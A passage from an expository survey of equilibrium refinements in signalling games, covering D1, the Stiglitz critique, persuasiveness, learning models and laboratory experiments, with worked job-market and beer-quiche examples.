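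Vida and colleagues also give the kind of limiting argument that Vaccari's model lacks. They approximate the continuous game by finite games with ever finer signals, and prove that their selected outcome is the limit of strategically stable outcomes.

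## Are the beliefs that D1 demands consistent?

D1 selects the Riley outcome however few low types there are. Suppose that 10% of workers in the two-type job market are low types. If nobody gets education, everyone earns 1.9. In the Riley outcome, low types get 1 and high types get 1.5 after the cost of their unit of education, so both types are worse off. The average wage is 1.9 in both cases, so the whole loss is the cost of the education that separates the types.

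The prediction looks even stranger as low types become rarer. With one low type in a million workers, the pooled wage is almost 2, yet under D1 each high type still gives up 0.5 to avoid being mistaken for a low type. With no low types at all, high types skip education and earn 2, so their predicted payoff jumps from 1.5 to 2 when the last low type disappears.

### The Stiglitz critique

Cho and Kreps reported an objection by Joseph Stiglitz in the same paper that introduced the intuitive criterion, and admitted there that the criterion is "not completely intuitive". Zeng reconstructs the objection for the two-type market. With 10% low types, it applies to any education level between 0.1 and 0.2, such as 0.15:

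1. Everyone expects no education and a wage of 1.9. At 0.15 units and the top wage of 2, a low type would get 1.85 and a high type 1.925. Only the high type could gain, so the employer takes a worker with 0.15 units for a high type and pays 2.
2. If the employer is right, high types choose 0.15, and anyone still without education is a low type. The wage without education should therefore fall to 1.
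3. Low types now get 1 without education and 1.85 with 0.15 units, so they follow.
4. With everyone at 0.15, the employer learns nothing and pays 1.9. High types end up with 1.825 and low types with 1.75, so both have lost by moving.

The intuitive criterion changes the employer's belief after a signal of 0.15, but after a signal of zero it keeps the old belief that nine workers in ten are high types. These beliefs cannot both be right once high types act on them. Wolitzky puts the critique another way, arguing that if deviating players can make speeches about their type, the model should include those speeches and the inferences drawn from them. An employer who expected high types to make such a speech would also infer something from a worker's silence.

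With D1, the inconsistency can appear even before any other belief has changed. D1 requires the employer to pay 2 even after a deviation to 0.02 units, and at that wage a low type would get 1.98 instead of 1.9. The low type would therefore deviate too, although D1 excludes it as a source of the deviation.

### How far a defence can go

Defenders reply that a refinement tests whether anyone would depart from an equilibrium that everyone expects, and doesn't predict what happens after it breaks down. If everyone expects pooling, the employer pays 1.9 to workers without education, and one worker's unexpected choice doesn't change that. Stiglitz's later steps describe how pooling would break down, as the criterion implies it would. In *Credible signals*, Streb (2018) proposes a refinement that respects the critique, but still allows in a footnote that a deviation may be profitable in a market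 with many workers if the market takes time to reach a new equilibrium.

This reply works against the argument about 0.15 units, because a low type would lose by moving there while the wage without education stayed at 1.9. It is weaker for 0.02 units. That hardly matters with two types, because the larger deviation is enough to reject pooling. But D1 is most useful in markets with three or more types, where it relies on the weaker kind of inference. In the three-type market, D1 attributed a deviation to 0.5 units to the medium type, which brought a wage of 2. The low type would also have gained at that wage, getting 1.5 instead of 1.36.

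Strategic stability is a better defence because it adds small mistakes to the game and computes every belief by Bayes' rule, so the beliefs cannot contradict one another. As before, pooling at zero education cannot survive if only high types sometimes choose a little education by mistake.

The weak point is the requirement that an equilibrium survive every pattern of mistakes. If both types were equally likely to choose an education level of 0.02 by mistake, the wage there would be 1.9 and nobody would choose it deliberately. Pooling fails once high types are about an eighth more likely than low types to make this mistake, and a smaller difference is enough for mistakes at lower levels of education. Such a difference is plausible, since the mistake costs a high type less, but rejecting pooling on these grounds requires a view about which type is more likely to make mistakes.

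The defence is also a stronger argument against pooling than for the Riley outcome. D1 selects the Riley outcome because every other outcome fails the test. One worker could upset pooling, but that doesn't show that the market would settle on an outcome that both types like less.

Some models avoid the critique because they have no off-path beliefs to restrict. For instance, the receiver may observe messages with noise, or players may learn from experience what unusual messages mean. In a model by Tommaso Denti that Wolitzky presents, the receiver must pay a small cost to observe the message. In the beer-quiche game, pooling on quiche requires a receiver who would often fight a beer drinker. But if nobody orders beer, the receiver has no reason to pay to observe the order, so the threat disappears. As the cost shrinks to zero, the equilibria in which the receiver monitors approach the one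 where everyone drinks beer. The intuitive criterion also selects that equilibrium, although the two approaches do not agree in every game.

### Deviations by groups

Under D1, a worker who deviates to 0.05 units does not upset the Riley outcome, because the employer takes that worker for a low type. Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry proposed a different test in 1986. After an unused message, the receiver looks for a group of types that could have sent it. If the receiver believes that the sender came from this group, with types in their prior proportions, every type in the group must do at least as well by sending the message as in equilibrium, at least one must do strictly better, and no type outside the group may gain. An equilibrium is a perfect sequential equilibrium if no such group exists for any unused message.

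With 10% low types, the Riley outcome fails the test because both types gain by deviating together. If the employer believes that both types choose 0.05 units, the wage is 1.9, so low types get 1.85 instead of 1 and high types get 1.875 instead of 1.5. Pooling at zero also fails, because high types alone can gain by deviating to 0.15. The test is stricter than the intuitive criterion, which already rules out every outcome except the Riley outcome, so this market has no perfect sequential equilibrium. If at least half the workers are low types, the pooled wage is at most 1.5, so high types have no reason to join the deviation and the Riley outcome passes.

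*Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) proposes a test that is somewhat stronger than the intuitive criterion and weaker than Grossman and Perry's. The test allows deviations by pools of similar types. Cai, Ye and Riley, after whom the Riley outcome is named, designed it to avoid selecting separation where separation makes no sense.

Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, object that Grossman and Perry fix the receiver's belief too precisely. Nobody has seen the deviation before, so the sender may not know what probability the receiver will assign to each type in the group. In Eső and Schummer's version, a deviation is credible if there is exactly one group whose members are precisely the types that gain from deviating, whatever the receiver believes about the members' relative likelihood.

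With 10% low types, high types alone form such a group at 0.15 units, so pooling fails. A group of both types cannot upset the Riley outcome, because the employer might think the deviator is a low type and pay 1. High types alone cannot upset it with 0.05 units either, because low types would also want the wage of 2. Eső and Schummer prove that only the Riley outcome is immune to credible deviations in monotonic signalling games that satisfy single crossing and a few regularity conditions.

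Eső and Schummer's argument avoids D1's hastiest inference, because the employer can trust the signal without comparing the types' break-even wages. In the three-type equilibrium where the low and medium types skip education, suppose the medium type deviates to 1 unit of education. At a wage of 2 it gets 1.5, more than its equilibrium payoff of 1.36, while the low type would get 1 and the high type 1.67, both less than in equilibrium. But this argument also holds the wage without education fixed, so Stiglitz's objection still applies, as Eső and Schummer acknowledge it does to arguments based on implicit speeches.

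Credible deviations can also remove equilibria that D1 leaves alone. In one of Eső and Schummer's examples, a worker decides whether to get an MBA. Half of workers are quantitative and half are not. Without the degree, either type gets 2. An employer who sees an MBA can make the worker finance chief, make the worker head of human resources, or grant a rise in the current job. The payoffs are:

| Worker | Finance chief | Human resources | Rise |
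|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Not quantitative | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In one equilibrium nobody gets an MBA, because the employer would think that a worker with an MBA was probably not quantitative and would assign them to human resources. This equilibrium passes D1 and even strategic stability, because the two types of worker would gain from different responses by the employer. But only a quantitative worker would want the employer to read the degree as a sign of quantitative ability, so getting an MBA is a credible deviation and the equilibrium fails.

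The same logic can select an outcome that is worse for every type than one it excludes. In a game from Eső and Schummer, the sender's type is 5 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, and the receiver prefers an action 2 below the type. The sender loses the distance between the action and the type, plus the cost of the message. Message m costs the low type m and the high type m/2. If both types send message 0, the action is 2.7, and the low type loses 0.7 and the high type 2.3. D1 allows this outcome, but credible deviations exclude it and leave only separation, where the low type sends 0 and the high type sends 1. The low type then loses 2 and the high type 2.5.

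Eső and Schummer treat immunity as a warning about a particular weakness rather than as a general prediction, since in some games every equilibrium may be vulnerable.

### Comparing whole equilibria

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, take the critique as a reason to change the method. If revising one belief forces the receiver to revise others, the revisions end only when all the beliefs are consistent and belong to another equilibrium. So the question is whether the receiver should interpret an unexpected message as part of that other equilibrium.

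Under the definition Zeng gives, equilibrium E defeats equilibrium F if some message is sent in E but not in F, every type that sends it in E does at least as well in E as in F, and at least one of those types does strictly better. An equilibrium is undefeated if no other equilibrium defeats it.

With 10% low types, pooling at an education level of 0.05 defeats the Riley outcome, since it gives low types 1.85 and high types 1.875. Pooling at zero defeats pooling at 0.05, and nothing defeats pooling at zero. Pooling at zero does not defeat the Riley outcome directly, because low types already choose zero education in the Riley outcome. With 60% low types the result reverses, because a high type gets 1.4 from pooling at zero and 1.5 from the Riley outcome. In an experiment reported in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014), this criterion fitted people's choices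 better than the intuitive criterion did.

Streb has a similar rule, under which a deviation counts only if it belongs to another equilibrium in which the deviating type is no worse off. The rule was prompted by a puzzle in Milgrom and Roberts's model of entry, which is why an incumbent should pay to signal low costs if the prior alone would keep a potential entrant out.

In a numerical version that Streb uses, customers buy 9 − P units at price P, the incumbent's unit cost is 1 or 3, and entry is profitable only if that cost is 3. If the probability of the low cost is at least 9/20, the entrant stays out unless it learns more. Both types of incumbent can then charge 5, the low-cost firm's ideal price, and over two periods the low-cost firm earns 32 and the high-cost firm 17. There is also a separating equilibrium in which the low-cost firm cuts its price to about 3.76 and earns 30.5, while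 the high-cost firm earns 13.

D1 does not remove this wasteful equilibrium. A high-cost firm gains from unexpectedly charging 5 if the entrant stays out with a probability above 0.2, while a low-cost firm gains only if that probability is above about 0.69. Under D1, the entrant therefore infers that the firm has high costs and enters, which deters both types from charging 5. Streb's rule removes the equilibrium because both types would prefer the pooling equilibrium.

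### Persuasiveness and the three-type market

When types disagree about which equilibrium is better, several outcomes are often undefeated. Zeng's criterion, persuasiveness, resolves more of these disagreements based on what happens to the objecting types once the others have moved.

In the three-type market, 35% of workers are low types, 20% medium and 45% high. One further equilibrium matters here. If medium and high types pool, their wage is (0.20 × 2 + 0.45 × 3)/0.65, or 2.69. Low types stay away only if 2.69 − m ≤ 1, so the pooled level must be at least 1.69. (Zeng prints 1.1, but a low type would gain by joining at that level, and the payoffs Zeng reports match 1.69.)

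| Equilibrium | Education: low, medium, high | Payoff: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pools | 0, 0, 0 | 2.10, 2.10, 2.10 |
| Low and medium pool | 0, 0, 3.27 | 1.36, 1.36, 1.91 |
| Riley outcome | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Medium and high pool | 0, 1.69, 1.69 | 1, 1.85, 2.13 |

Medium and high types both prefer the last equilibrium to the Riley outcome, so the last equilibrium is more persuasive. They also prefer it to the equilibrium in which low and medium types pool. However, the high type gains 0.03 and the medium type loses 0.25 in moving to it from full pooling.

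Zeng resolves the disagreement with an unravelling argument. If high types move to 1.69 units of education and medium types stay at zero, the employer knows that workers without education are low or medium types, and pays them 1.36. A medium type would get 1.85 by moving to 1.69 too, so it does. Even if medium types stayed at zero, high types would have no reason to return, because the employer would pay them 3 at 1.69 units and they would get 2.44. The employer can therefore explain a move to 1.69 by both types, although one of the types would have preferred that nobody moved.

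The general definition works in the same way. Take a message that some types send in equilibrium E, and suppose at least one of them strictly prefers E to F. The senders that find E at least as good as F leave F first. E is more persuasive than F if the remaining senders can then follow in some order, each finding E at least as good as F once the types before it have left.

Under conditions close to Cho and Sobel's, Zeng proves that one pure-strategy equilibrium is more persuasive than every other that gives the sender different payoffs. This equilibrium is the best for the highest type, with ties broken by the next highest type and so on. The main step is to show that if some type refused to follow, one could construct another equilibrium that was better for that type and no worse for the types above it, so the selected equilibrium would not have been the best by this ranking.

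The criteria compare as follows:

| Criterion | Two types, 10% low | Two types, 60% low | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Riley | Riley | Riley |
| Immunity to credible deviations | Riley | Riley | Riley |
| Perfect sequential equilibrium | none | Riley | none |
| Undefeated equilibrium | pooling at 0 | Riley | everyone pools, or medium and high pool |
| Persuasiveness | pooling at 0 | Riley | medium and high pool |

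In the two-type market, all five criteria agree when low types are the majority. The choice among them matters when low types are in the minority, which is when Stiglitz's objection applies.

Persuasiveness gives a consistent account of beliefs, but it does not select what is best for workers as a whole. In the three-type market, it selects an outcome in which high types get 0.03 more than under full pooling and low types get 1.10 less. The average payoff falls from 2.10 to about 1.68. The prediction is also sensitive to the mix of types. If 5% of workers switched from low to high types, workers would get 2.20 under full pooling, and high types would get only 2.14 by pooling with medium types, so persuasiveness would select full pooling.

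It also doesn't remove every jump from the predictions. In the two-type market, high types switch from one unit of education to none as the share of low types falls to a half. Their payoff is 1.5 on both sides of the switch, but the low type's payoff jumps from 1 to 1.5. This jump is easier to defend than D1's because it happens where high types are indifferent, whereas D1's happens when a type's already tiny share falls to zero.

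Zeng finds some support for persuasiveness in insurance markets where customers know their own risk. When customers propose contracts, the intuitive criterion selects the Riley outcome. When insurers propose them, Charles Wilson's solution can select pooling. Martin Hellwig asked why the prediction should depend on who moves first when the reasoning behind the two solutions looks so similar. Provided that insurers cannot use profits on one contract to cover losses on another, persuasiveness selects Wilson's outcome even when customers propose, so the prediction no longer depends on who moves first.

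### Cycles and cheap talk

Outside monotonic games, there may be no most persuasive equilibrium. In an example that Zeng takes from Mailath and his colleagues, three equally likely types can send one of four messages, and the fourth ends the game with a payoff of 2 to the sender. The equilibria are:

| Equilibrium | Who sends what | Payoff: types 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | types 1 and 3 send message 1; type 2 sends message 4 | 5, 2, 4 |
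| B | types 1 and 2 send message 2; type 3 sends message 4 | 4, 5, 2 |
| C | types 2 and 3 send message 3; type 1 sends message 4 | 2, 4, 5 |
| D | all send message 4 | 2, 2, 2 |

Types 1 and 3 prefer A to B, types 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and types 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A is more persuasive than B, B is more persuasive than C, and C is more persuasive than A. All three are more persuasive than D. All four equilibria pass D1, but none is undefeated or perfect sequential.

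Zeng suggests that players might reasonably settle on equilibrium D because the receiver can always doubt what the first three messages mean. That may be sensible for this game, but it doesn't follow from persuasiveness, since D is the least persuasive equilibrium. Zeng leaves open how to choose when no equilibrium is uniquely most persuasive.

Because the criterion compares equilibria and not off-path beliefs, it can also select among cheap-talk equilibria, where D1 has no force. Zeng applies it to three games by Joseph Farrell. When both types gain from being recognised, persuasiveness selects the informative equilibrium, and when both lose it selects babbling. Farrell's third game is closer to Stiglitz's critique:

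| Receiver's belief | Type 1's payoff | Type 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sender is type 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sender is type 2 | −1 | 0 |
| No information | 0 | 2 |

Babbling is the only equilibrium, but Farrell's own test, neologism-proofness, rejects it because type 1 would gain from announcing itself and type 2 would not gain from copying the announcement. If type 1 did announce itself, however, the receiver would infer type 2 from silence, and type 2's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Type 2 would then copy the announcement to get 1, so the announcement would no longer be credible. Persuasiveness keeps the babbling equilibrium because there is no other equilibrium in which the receiver could interpret the announcement.

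The Crawford–Sobel model is harder because different sender types necessarily prefer different equilibria, as Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) note in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*. Streb works through a case with a uniform state and a bias of 0.2. Babbling leads to an action of 0.5. The only informative equilibrium divides the states at 0.1 and leads to actions of 0.05 and 0.55. Senders with states between 0.075 and 0.325 prefer babbling and the rest prefer the informative equilibrium, so Streb's basic rule is circular.

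An unravelling step like Zeng's removes the circularity in this case. If senders with states above 0.325 announce that the state is high, the remaining senders have an average state of about 0.16, so the receiver would take an action of about 0.16 for anyone who did not make the announcement. A sender with a state just below 0.325, whose ideal action is just below 0.525, would rather make the announcement and get 0.55. The same reasoning applies to the next sender down, until only senders with states below 0.1 are left, which is the informative equilibrium. Streb selects the same equilibrium by iterating the original rule, but does not know whether the iteration works in other games. Zeng reports that persuasiveness does not uniquely select the most informative equilibrium in the Crawford–Sobel model, and that no known criterion selects a single outcome in both that model and Spence's.

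## Do learning models and laboratory play support D1?

Whether pooling at zero education survives small mistakes depends on which type of worker is more likely to make them. In learning models, senders experiment instead of making mistakes. A sender who doesn't yet know how receivers respond to an unusual message may send it to find out, and some types have more reason to do so than others. These models support the intuitive criterion fairly broadly, but D1 only under narrower conditions. In the laboratory, people often avoid equilibria that fail the weaker refinements, but play in the game that best isolates D1's strongest requirement doesn't clearly support it.

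### Experiments instead of mistakes

Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, start with a small example. The sender is equally likely to be a high or a low type and chooses In or Out. Out gives both players 0. After In, the receiver chooses Up or Down:

| Sender's type | Sender's payoff: Up, Down | Receiver's payoff: Up, Down |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, −2 | 2, 0 |
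| Low | 1, −3 | −1, 0 |

The receiver prefers Up if the sender is the high type with probability above 1/3. In one equilibrium, both types choose Out because the receiver would respond to In with Down. The intuitive criterion allows this equilibrium, since either type would gain from choosing In if the receiver responded with Up. D1 rules it out because the high type gains from In whenever the probability of Up is above 1/2, while the low type gains only when it is above 3/4.

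Now one sender of each type and one receiver play this game every period. The receiver chooses a single action for both senders and then sees what each did. A sender who chooses Out learns nothing about the response to In. Both senders start by thinking that Down is slightly more likely than Up, so impatient senders choose Out for ever. A patient sender may choose In despite the likely loss, because if the receiver turns out to favour Up, the sender can choose In from then on.

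With enough patience, pooling on Out breaks down in three steps:

1. The high type gives up on In no earlier than the low type does, because at the same beliefs In is always worth 1 more to the high type.
2. The number of failures that the high type will tolerate grows without limit as its patience grows.
3. The receiver sees In at least as often from the high type as from the low type, eventually puts more than 1/3 on the high type, and switches to Up.

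In a numerical case, the receiver at first expects In from the high type a quarter of the time and from the low type three-quarters of the time, so it responds with Down. Two periods of In from the high type are enough to change this response. Players who care only about the present stay at Out, but with a discount factor of at least 0.92, the high type ends up choosing In and the receiver Up.

Fudenberg and He's general model has large populations of senders and receivers who meet at random and learn only from their own encounters. Newcomers replace some of them over time, so a few inexperienced senders are always trying unusual messages. The results describe steady states in the limit, first as lifetimes become very long and then as senders become very patient. This order ensures that most senders have finished experimenting. Fudenberg and He don't know whether the results hold in the opposite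 order.

### Who experiments with which message?

To compare types, Fudenberg and He define type compatibility. Type t′ is more compatible with message m than type t is if, for every strategy α of the receiver,

u(t, m, α) ≥ u(t, m″, α) for all m″ ≠ m implies u(t′, m, α) > u(t′, m″, α) for all m″ ≠ m.

Type t′ is more compatible with message m than type t if m is the only best message for t′ whenever it is one of t's best messages. Fudenberg and He prove that the more compatible type then sends m at least as often over its lifetime as the less compatible type. Patient learning therefore leads only to equilibria that satisfy their compatibility criterion. Under this criterion, a receiver who sees an unused message must not raise the probability of the less compatible type relative to the more compatible one, provided the more compatible type could gain from the message. In the beer-quiche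 game, surly senders are more compatible with beer than wimpy ones, so the receiver cannot treat beer as a sign of a wimpy sender, and the criterion rules out pooling on quiche.

This is weaker than D1 in two ways. First, the receiver still puts some weight on the less compatible type, as under divinity, because inexperienced senders of that type experiment too. Second, D1 compares an unused message only with what each type gets in equilibrium, whereas a sender who is still learning also compares it with other messages that might turn out well.

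The second difference matters in the job market. Suppose a worker expects a wage of 1.6 for half a unit of education, 2 for a full unit and 1 for anything else. A low type would choose half a unit, for a payoff of 1.1, but a high type would choose the full unit, for 1.5. If the wage were instead 1.4 for half a unit and 1 for anything else, a high type would choose half a unit and a low type would get no education. So neither type is more compatible with half a unit than the other. High types are more compatible than low types only with the highest level on offer, where their cost advantage is greatest.

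### What if players know each other's payoffs?

In the first model, players know only their own payoffs. In a companion paper, Fudenberg and He's *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017), senders can rule out responses that no receiver would choose, and receivers can rule out messages that a type would never send. If the receiver strictly prefers one response to each message in use, patient learning in this model leads only to rationality-compatible equilibria (RCE). After an unused message, an RCE excludes the same types as the intuitive criterion and also applies the compatibility restriction. If every type would lose from the message, neither restriction applies.

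Fudenberg and He also define a stricter condition, uniform RCE, under which every response that respects compatibility must deter every type. With some further strictness assumptions, learning can reach any such equilibrium from suitable initial beliefs. The conditions are nested, from strictest to weakest:

uniform RCE → universal divinity → RCE → intuitive criterion → Nash equilibrium

Divinity is also stricter than RCE. D1 lies between divinity and universal divinity, so it rejects everything that RCE rejects and allows every uniform RCE outcome, which learning can reach. The two theorems don't determine whether learning can reach outcomes that satisfy RCE but not uniform RCE.

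The three-type job market falls in this gap. D1 rejects the equilibrium where low and medium types skip education, because it attributes a deviation to 0.5 units to the medium type. If education and wages vary on a fine grid, no type is more compatible than another with 0.5 units, and all three could gain from it at a wage of 3. Under RCE, Fudenberg and He's necessary condition, the employer can therefore take the deviator for a low type, so the equilibrium that D1 rejects survives.

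Another of their examples illustrates the sufficient condition. A worker chooses no higher education, college or a PhD, and employers pay a low, medium or high wage, worth 0, 6 or 9. College is enjoyable, adding 2 to a high type's payoff and 1 to a low type's. A PhD subtracts 2 from a high type's payoff and 4 from a low type's. The two types are equally common, and employers would pay the medium wage to a worker who is equally likely to be either type.

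In one equilibrium everyone goes to college and earns the medium wage, so high types get 8 and low types 7. A PhD would give high types at most 7 and low types at most 5. Low types are more compatible with skipping college, so a worker who skips it earns at most the medium wage, worth 6. Learning can therefore reach this pooling equilibrium. In another equilibrium everyone gets a PhD, because employers would pay the low wage for anything less. D1 allows both equilibria, but the second isn't a uniform RCE. An employer who kept the prior belief about a worker without higher education would pay the medium wage, and both types would then skip the PhD.

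Knowing the other side's payoffs can also change who experiments. In a variant of beer-quiche, the sender can stay out or enter, and one response to entry is attractive to wimpy senders but never optimal for the receiver. If senders don't know that it is never optimal, wimpy senders may enter more often than surly ones in the hope of getting that response, and an equilibrium in which nobody enters can pass the compatibility criterion. If they do know, surly senders experiment more than wimpy ones, and everyone enters in the only RCE.

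In another example, senders who don't know the receivers' payoffs try a message in the hope of a response worth 5, and receivers learn who sends it. If senders know that no receiver would choose that response, they never experiment with the message, so receivers keep their initial beliefs about who would send it.

*Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) extends Fudenberg and He's restriction beyond signalling games and proves that the more general concept implies the compatibility criterion in signalling games.

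### Letting senders explain themselves

Stiglitz's objection concerned speeches that deviating senders might make but that the model left out. *Justified Communication Equilibrium* (Clark and Fudenberg, 2021) includes them. A sender chooses a costly signal and also sends a free message, such as "I am a high type". Receivers are initially trusting, meaning that they act on such a claim unless they have personally met a sender for whom it was false. Senders play many more times than receivers, so most receivers meet only experienced senders.

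A type is justified for a signal if some response would make it willing to send the signal without making any other type strictly prefer to send it. The response can be any mixture of actions that are each optimal under some belief. In a justified communication equilibrium, at least one message accompanying each signal must lead the receiver to respond as if the sender's type were justified for that signal.

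If a response keeps all the justified types at their equilibrium choices, it makes the signal strictly unprofitable for every other type. Experienced senders of those other types therefore rarely make the false claim, so few receivers catch a lie and the claim remains credible. Because the messages are part of the game, the model also determines how receivers respond to silence.

Clark and Fudenberg show that this concept and D1 can each reject equilibria that the other allows. In the hiring game where D1 allowed no firm to hire but universal divinity did not, justified communication equilibrium also rules out the no-hiring outcome. A second version of that game gives the opposite result:

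| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 1 | −5 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

The worker now wants to work hard for a high- or medium-quality firm and do little for a low-quality one. Medium effort is best when the worker is unsure, so no belief makes both high and low effort optimal, and D1 considers only mixtures that are optimal under a single belief. If medium and low effort are equally likely, for example, a low-quality firm breaks even and a medium-quality firm gains 1. D1 therefore excludes the low-quality firm, which rules out the equilibrium in which no firm hires.

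In a population of learners, however, some workers can choose high effort while others choose low effort. Newcomers choose high effort because they trust firms that claim to be good. Workers who have been hired before choose low effort because they have mostly met low-quality firms, which experiment with hiring the longest. If a fifth of workers choose high effort and the rest low effort, a low-quality firm breaks even by hiring, while the other firms lose. Learning can therefore lead to no hiring in the long run, although D1 rejects that outcome.

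Learning theory supports D1 most strongly in games where all types rank every mixture of reasonable responses in the same way. The conflict disappears in these games, which include the job-market game, because justified communication equilibrium, D1 and NWBR select the same outcomes. If Cho and Sobel's other conditions also hold and the grid of signals is fine enough, any outcome that survives is close to the Riley outcome.

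Spence's job market fits the assumptions badly. Clark and Fudenberg have in mind senders that are institutions, such as firms offering incentive pay, and receivers who are individuals. Spence's sender is a worker who gets an education once or twice, while the receiver is an employer who may see thousands of applicants. Clark and Fudenberg have found no interesting restrictions for populations in which senders and receivers interact equally often. A market in which firms repeatedly issue securities to small investors fits better.

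The outcome of learning also depends on whether receivers initially trust senders' claims. Suppose one type always prefers to stay out, and the other would enter if receivers recognised it. The intuitive criterion requires the second type to enter. But if receivers start out sceptical of every claim, both types can stay out permanently, because too few senders enter to change the receivers' minds.

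The theorem also assumes that the share of each type stays fixed as lifetimes grow. If one worker in a million is a low type, an employer who hires a few hundred people will probably never meet one. The limit, in which employers have seen many low types, then poorly describes what such an employer has learned.

### A laboratory test of six refinements

In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1990), Banks, Camerer and Porter tested whether people play the more refined of two equilibria. They ran 13 sessions with students from three American universities and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each period, a computer randomly and anonymously paired six participants. The sender in each pair learned which of two equally likely types they were and chose one of three messages, and the receiver then chose one of three actions. Groups usually played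 a game for ten periods before switching to another, and participants earned about $20 on average.

Two of the games had a single equilibrium. In each of the other six, one equilibrium satisfied a refinement and the other satisfied only the next weaker condition. The results for periods six to ten were:

| Condition that separates the two equilibria | More refined | Less refined | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
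| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| NWBR | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Strategic stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

D1 selects the more refined equilibrium in the first four games and allows both in the last two. In the third game, where D1 and the intuitive criterion give different predictions, the equilibrium D1 selects was four times as common as the other, but almost half the outcomes matched neither.

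The fourth game separates D1 from divinity. With two types, universal divinity is equivalent to D1. In the equilibrium that D1 rejects, both types send message 3 and get 3 points. Type 2 would gain by switching to message 1 if the receiver then took the favourable action with probability above 1/3, while type 1 would need a probability above 1/2. D1 therefore requires the receiver to be certain that a sender of message 1 is type 2 and to take the favourable action. Divinity allows the receiver to keep the prior belief and take an action that deters both types.

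The equilibrium that D1 selects gives each type only 2 points. Both types prefer the other equilibrium, so the game also tests D1 against the undefeated criterion, which rejects the equilibrium that D1 selects. The two equilibria were about equally common in periods six to ten. One group continued for twenty periods, and in the last ten, 23% of its outcomes matched the equilibrium that D1 selects and 47% matched the one that D1 rejects. These are only 30 plays by six people, but they give no sign that experience was moving the group towards the D1 equilibrium.

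D1 correctly identified the type more willing to send message 1, which 71% of type-2 senders chose, compared with 37% of type-1 senders. Still, about a third of its senders were type 1, enough to make the cautious response better for receivers than the one D1 implies. This is not a clean test of what receivers infer from an unexpected message, because many of these senders may have been playing the equilibrium in which everyone sends message 1.

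In the published abstract, Banks and colleagues write that participants seem to select more refined equilibria "up to divinity", but that outcomes depend on the game. In the working paper, they explain why the table doesn't establish a general threshold. Participants who reliably followed the intuitive criterion would have done so in both the divinity game and the game above it in the table. But both equilibria in the divinity game satisfy the criterion, and together they account for only 53% of outcomes, less than the intuitive equilibrium alone in the other game.

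Banks and colleagues attribute most departures from equilibrium to the senders. The theory predicted that both types would send the same message in all but one of the games, but senders tended to choose the message from whichever equilibrium paid their own type more. Receivers usually responded sensibly to what senders did. The participants also worked from payoff tables, in which an unexpected message had no everyday meaning, whereas an employer who sees an unusual diploma has more information for interpreting it.

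### How early play can lead to the less refined equilibrium

Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, changed the payoffs of signalling games without changing which equilibria existed or which of them a refinement would select. Play developed differently as a result, with the more refined equilibrium more common under some payoffs and the less refined one more common under others.

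A version of beer-quiche with made-up payoffs shows how this can happen. As in the original game, nine in ten senders are surly, and the receiver wants to fight only the wimpy ones.

| Sender | Beer, no fight | Beer, fight | Quiche, no fight | Quiche, fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wimpy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

As in the original game, both types can pool on beer or on quiche in equilibrium, and the intuitive criterion rejects pooling on quiche. If inexperienced senders expect a 50% chance of a fight after either breakfast, surly senders expect 1.5 from beer and 2 from quiche, so they choose quiche. Wimpy senders expect 2 from beer and 1.5 from quiche, so they choose beer. Receivers learn to fight beer drinkers but not quiche eaters. Wimpy senders then switch to quiche, and play settles on pooling on quiche, the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion rejects. In the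 original game, surly senders start with beer and wimpy senders with quiche, and the same process leads both types to pool on beer.

Very patient senders would eventually undo this result. A surly sender who gets 2 from quiche could still gain from beer and would keep testing it, while a wimpy sender who gets 3 could not gain. Receivers would come to associate beer with surly senders. But participants who play a game for ten periods have little reason to keep giving up payoff to test beer. The learning theorems and the experiments are therefore compatible, because the theorems apply to people who go on experimenting for a very long time and the experiments show where people can settle before then.

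*Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* compares Brandts and Holt's account of how beliefs form with a more general learning model by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho. Brandts and Holt's account correctly predicts which way players switch, but not how fast. The more general model predicts the speed better.

The size of the possible gain seems to matter too. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms that knew more than investors about their own value could burn money as a signal before selling shares. The principle behind the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone. These results count against D1 too and agree with Schmidt and Buell's experiment on the undefeated criterion. The amount a more valuable firm could earn by deviating and successfully revealing its value, which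 D1 ignores, helped to predict the outcome.

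## What can select among cheap-talk equilibria, where D1 is silent?

D1 gives predictions for costly signals, though laboratory play does not always match them. It gives none for cheap talk, because any cheap-talk equilibrium outcome can arise with every message in use, which leaves no off-path beliefs to restrict.

Strategic stability also fails to select among cheap-talk equilibria. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which the players have no conflict of interest. The state is low or high with equal probability, the receiver chooses a low or a high action, and both players get 2 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the sender picks one of two messages at random, the receiver picks an action at random, and each has an expected payoff of 1.

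Suppose the sender is slightly more likely to send the first message by mistake when the state is low. The sender can make up for this by choosing the second message a little more often in that state. This doesn't lower the sender's payoff, because the sender is indifferent between the messages. The receiver can offset mistakes in the same way. Babbling therefore survives any pattern of rare mistakes, although two people who shared a language would surely do better.

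### Credible new statements

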